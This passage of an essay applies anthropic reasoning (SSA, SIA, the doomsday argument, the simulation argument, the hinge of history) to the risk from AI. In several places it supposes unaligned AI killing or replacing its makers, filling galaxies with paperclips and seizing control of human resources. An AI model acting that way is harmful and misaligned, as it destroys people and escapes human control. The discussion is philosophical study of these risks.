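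SIA cancels the shift. It multiplies the probability of each future by N, the total number of observers in that future, while the chance of having our place in the order of births is 1/N. The two factors multiply to one, so the original probabilities are unchanged.

### Whether a tiled universe contains observers

The machines that make the paperclips might be observers. If the AI puts one conscious controller at every star, and the 20 billion reachable galaxies average 100 million stars each, there would be 2 × 10¹⁸ controllers, or 20 million for every person who has ever lived. SSA would then count heavily against the paperclip future too. If the AI instead has one mind per galaxy, it adds only 20 billion observers to the 100 billion people who have ever lived, and SSA hardly counts against that future.

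The same AI could therefore look very improbable or quite ordinary, depending on how many observers we count it as. Even if we knew it was conscious, we would still need to know whether a million linked computers make up one observer or a million.

An AI could also fill space with observers on purpose. If its makers told it to maximize happiness, it might make vast numbers of tiny, contented minds. Whether SSA counts against that future depends on whether such simple minds belong in our reference class.

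### Whether SIA is a fair answer

Olum defends SIA with a version of God's coin toss in which an experimenter picks people at random from a large pool of volunteers, ten after heads or a thousand after tails. A volunteer who is picked should strongly suspect tails, since tails made her 100 times as likely to be picked. If the experimenter had instead promised to include her whichever way the coin landed, being picked would give her no evidence about the toss. But the experimenter could not promise this to everyone, because there are only ten places after heads. Olum thinks our existence is like being picked at random, since it is hard to see why the universe had to include us in particular.

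Olum also points out that the doomsday argument seems to imply that people have strange powers. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. People firmly commit to colonizing space if it explodes and to staying on Earth if it doesn't. An explosion would then put them among the first few of a huge population, so the doomsday argument implies that an explosion is now very unlikely. The same reasoning applies even if the star has already exploded but its light has not yet reached Earth. Bostrom has argued that this is less absurd than it looks, but Olum finds it easier to reject the doomsday argument.

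Olum suggested that a theory might be improbable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would stop SIA from favouring huge universes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that this does not make SIA more believable. They compare two theories that agree about the size of the universe, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers per unit of volume. Because the sizes are equal, Olum's suggestion does not penalise either theory relative to the other, and SIA still favours the crowded one by a trillion to one.

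Some would reject both the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the doomsday argument by letting the reference class depend on what a person knows at the time. A class that leaves out everyone who lives after expansion begins removes the doomsday argument's shift towards doom without favouring universes with more people. But this approach leaves some freedom in choosing the class, so two reasonable people could still disagree about doomsday.

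### Versions based on time and place

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott makes a similar argument about time. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it, so its future should last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so by this argument it should last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Gott also concludes that we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy.

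Olum objects that long-lived things are more likely to be around for us to find, which cancels the effect, as SIA does for people. For example, a radioactive nucleus that has already lasted a year has the same chance of decaying tomorrow as a new one. He also checked Gott's rule against 20 years of Broadway shows. By the rule, a show that has run for four days has a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but only 78% of such shows did.

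The age of our species also seems nearly irrelevant to the danger from AI. As Olum says of new technologies generally, it hardly matters how many people lived before anyone could destroy the species. He expects people either to die out fairly soon or to spread through the Galaxy and last a very long time. Gott's smooth range of lifetimes doesn't allow for such a split. Gott's rule also covers only how long people last, so an AI that replaced them could still colonize the Galaxy.

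Simpson (2016) claims in *Apocalypse Now?* that SIA does not cancel his doomsday argument. He averages over the ways observers might be spread through space, and finds that favouring a larger total number of observers does not change how many we should expect locally. He puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. His result seems to depend on how we expect observers to be divided between civilizations. If we start instead with a prior for the size of our own civilization, as Olum does, SIA cancels the argument again, because a short history and a long one each contain exactly one person with your place in the order of births.

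### Why we are not in a large civilization already

SSA also causes trouble when we count only observers who exist now. Most theories of the universe's rapid early growth predict that it is infinite, in which case some civilizations must already have filled their galaxies. Olum estimates in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that such a civilization has 10¹⁹ members, while ours has about 10¹⁰. Even if nine in ten civilizations are small, only one observer in 100 million belongs to a small one, so SSA wrongly predicts that we almost certainly belong to a large one.

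Unaligned AI would explain very little about why we find ourselves in a small civilization, even if it killed its makers 999 times out of 1,000. If AIs usually replace their makers and fill galaxies with paperclips, large domains could be common while large populations are rare. But for a random observer to have even a 50% chance of being in a small civilization, no more than about one civilization in a billion could be large and full of observers. If a tenth of civilizations expand, all but about one in 100 million of those expansions would have to be empty of observers.

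Olum thinks the best explanation may be that several obstacles act together. Perhaps only a tenth of civilizations survive nuclear war, a tenth of those survive nanotechnology, a tenth of those still consist of separate individuals, and so on. Nine such steps would leave one civilization in a billion, though he admits this is a stretch.

We could also treat ourselves as a typical civilization instead of as typical individuals. Belonging to a small civilization would then be unsurprising, since most are small. Olum answers with another experiment, in which half the groups have ten members and half have a thousand. Volunteers should expect to be in a large group, even if each group discusses the question together.

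In *Too Early?*, Ćirković replies that hardly any civilizations have become large so far, because the universe used to be more hostile to life. It contained less of the elements that make rocky planets, and gamma-ray bursts, explosions that can kill life across much of a galaxy, were more frequent. In his model, the chance that a civilization has become large by time t is p₀(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where p₀ is the value this chance approaches as t grows and τ measures how slowly conditions improve.

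The difficulty is that τ has to be very large. With Olum's figures, p₀ is 0.1, and the chance today would have to be about one in a billion for half of all observers to live in small civilizations. If t is 10 billion years, τ must then be about 10¹⁸ years, far longer than the few billion years over which planets have formed. Ćirković adds that several slow steps could together lower the chance. But any step before a small civilization arises, such as the evolution of complex life, also makes small civilizations rarer, so it does little to change the ratio of small civilizations to large ones.

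His reply also covers only observers alive now. If civilizations become large later, most observers are still to come, and the doomsday argument applies again. SIA deals with both cases, because the number of observers in vast populations elsewhere raises the probability of a theory that predicts them by as much as our not being among them lowers it. Our position is still unusual, but it is no longer a reason to doubt that other civilizations become large.

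### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applies SSA to the minds of AIs themselves. He defines a superintelligent AI as one that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- if anyone creates one such AI, many will follow;
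- if there are many, most of the conscious experience in history will be theirs;
- since our experience is probably typical, most of it is probably not theirs.

He concludes that we will probably not create a superintelligent AI.

Ordinary SSA can't support the third premise, because animals greatly outnumber people, and if many of them are conscious, humans are not typical observers. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by its "size", so that a human mind counts for more than a mouse's. He grants that nobody has shown human minds are large enough to make up for the number of animals. Without a way to measure size, we can't easily tell whether the weighting describes something real or was chosen to make humans typical.

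The argument is weakest where it assumes that superintelligent AIs would be conscious. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody creates superintelligent AIs, a 25% chance that people create conscious ones and a 25% chance that they create unconscious ones. If human experience would be only a millionth of all experience in the conscious case, finding ourselves to be human practically rules that case out. The chance of superintelligence then falls from 50% to 33%, but the chance of unconscious superintelligence rises from 25% to 33%. So the argument could increase the probability of an AI that fills space without experiencing anything.

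Pereira considers this objection in the form of John Searle's claim that no digital computer could understand anything, however well it manipulated symbols. He answers that single neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious. This is a good reply to the claim that AIs can't be conscious, but his argument requires that they actually be conscious. SIA would also cancel the whole shift, as it does for the doomsday argument.

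### The simulation argument

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: our species is very likely to die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilizations that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. To see why, suppose that one civilization in a thousand gains this ability and runs a million simulations of histories like ours. Simulated histories would then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, and the people in them would have no obvious way to tell that they were simulated.

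An unaligned AI might run such simulations too. If it expected to meet rivals, it would have a reason to study how civilizations come to build AIs and what those AIs want. It could run the simulations on a small share of its computers and turn the rest of its matter into paperclips. A universe filled with paperclips would then also contain many simulated people who thought they lived before any AI had expanded.

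Pereira doubts that we are simulated, because a computer can't reproduce a world as complex as its own in real time. But a simulation needs to include only the people and whatever they look at. He accepts that such a simulation could hold more minds than the world outside it, though he expects their surroundings to be poor in detail. Whether they would be too poor depends on how much detail a person needs, and nobody inspects most of the atoms in a room.

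If we are in a simulation, our early position is no longer surprising. Simulations also undercut the SIA argument for a late filter, and the effect can be very large. In an example from Xu, a civilization expands and creates a trillion times as many simulated observers per galaxy as real civilizations at our stage would have contained, so SIA favours that universe by a trillion to one. Even someone who first thought it a million times less likely than a universe of failed civilizations should end up thinking it a million times more likely.

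Xu adds that exactly how often civilizations expand makes little difference, as long as together they take most of the available resources. We therefore learn little from SIA about the obstacles facing real civilizations. We would also learn little from an empty sky, since the simulators could have left the aliens out.

The argument for a late filter applies again if we assume that we are not simulated, because simulated observers are then irrelevant. If we are simulated, we may face a different kind of late filter. The simulators may end the simulation before we leave our planet, because a civilization that fills galaxies would take far more computing to simulate than one on a single planet.

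We may still have reason to act as if we were at the real start of history. Suppose there is one real Earth and a million simulated ones, and people on all of them reason alike. They consider a precaution that would slightly inconvenience everyone but raise by one percentage point the chance that the real Earth stops an unaligned AI from taking 500 million galaxies. If every Earth adopts it, it saves an average of 5 million galaxies in exchange for a small inconvenience on each of the million and one Earths. Someone who cares about the total should therefore adopt the precaution, even though their own Earth is almost certainly simulated. The case for adopting it is much weaker for someone who cares only about their own Earth.

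### A universe already under someone's control

If we are simulated, somebody already has power over everything an AI here could reach. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever dominates the cosmos at the largest scale, which could be simulators, distant civilizations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks there probably is a host, partly because a very large or infinite universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilizations somewhere. He suggests that the host may have norms, and that it might be prudent for an AI built here to follow them.

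How much this would restrain an AI depends on which kind of host exists. Simulators could switch off a paperclip maximizer, but a civilization beyond the limit of travel could never reach it. Bostrom proposes that such a civilization might still influence an AI by predicting what it would do and rewarding good behaviour by making something the AI values elsewhere. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could be rewarded with paperclips in a distant galaxy. This would work only if the AI cared about paperclips it could never detect and believed that someone was predicting its choices and would keep the bargain. The existence of powerful civilizations somewhere in an infinite universe is therefore little reason, on its own, to expect an AI here to show restraint.

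### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous period that will determine whether humanity survives and spreads through the Galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures the influence of a time by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. He describes two views that would make our time highly influential. The first is that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will later fall. The second, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people will soon build an AI whose goals determine how all the reachable galaxies are used.

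MacAskill thinks we are quite unlikely to be at the hinge of history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, then under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) our prior chance of being among the million most influential people is only one in a million trillion. He accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but doesn't think they are strong enough to overcome such a low prior.

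In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's prior is calculated as if the vast future were certain, whereas Parfit thought our time important because that future might never come. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the right prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, and futures with small N contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

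Using SSA here raises a related problem. If we treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, then our being among the first 100 billion people is strong evidence, by the doomsday argument, against there being a trillion trillion in total. So SSA can't give us both a confident belief in the vast future and a tiny prior for our influence over it.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time as people have learned more, and should keep growing. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of the size of the future and had moral beliefs that now seem badly wrong. Mogensen replies that this would make us the most influential people so far, and that SSA should make us doubt that too. He adds that it is unclear what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent on increasing the number of altruists, but seems to treat other lasting changes in values as direct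 spending. If we don't count how people in 1600 shaped the values of later generations, we will underestimate their influence.

Ordinary evidence can overcome even a very low prior. The chance of winning a lottery may be one in 10 million, but a winner who checks the printed numbers can be confident, because she would almost never see her numbers printed if she had lost. Evidence that we live at a hinge of history must likewise be much more probable at a hinge than at other times. The feeling of living at a decisive moment fails this test, since people in many periods have had it.

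Our early date is stronger evidence that we are unusually influential. If the million most influential people all live among the first 100 billion, then learning that we are among those 100 billion raises our chance of being one of the million from one in a million trillion to one in 100,000. If the million are all alive when people build the first superintelligence, and that is happening now, a random person among the 8 billion alive has a one in 8,000 chance of being one of them. The chance would be higher for someone who works on such an AI, and MacAskill himself says that particular people, as well as particular times, can be influential.

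These figures assume that the first superintelligence would determine what happens to the galaxies. An AI that kept its goals through many redesigns would be better evidence for that, as would a proof that later generations could not undo its decisions. We would also need evidence that people can affect which goals it has. MacAskill distinguishes a pivotal time from an influential one, and gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing it. People who build a superintelligence without knowing how to shape its goals would be in a similar position.

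In that case, MacAskill's advice to invest could be sensible if people are likely to still be in charge when they come to spend the money, since money that earns 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. An AI that takes control before then would also take the money.
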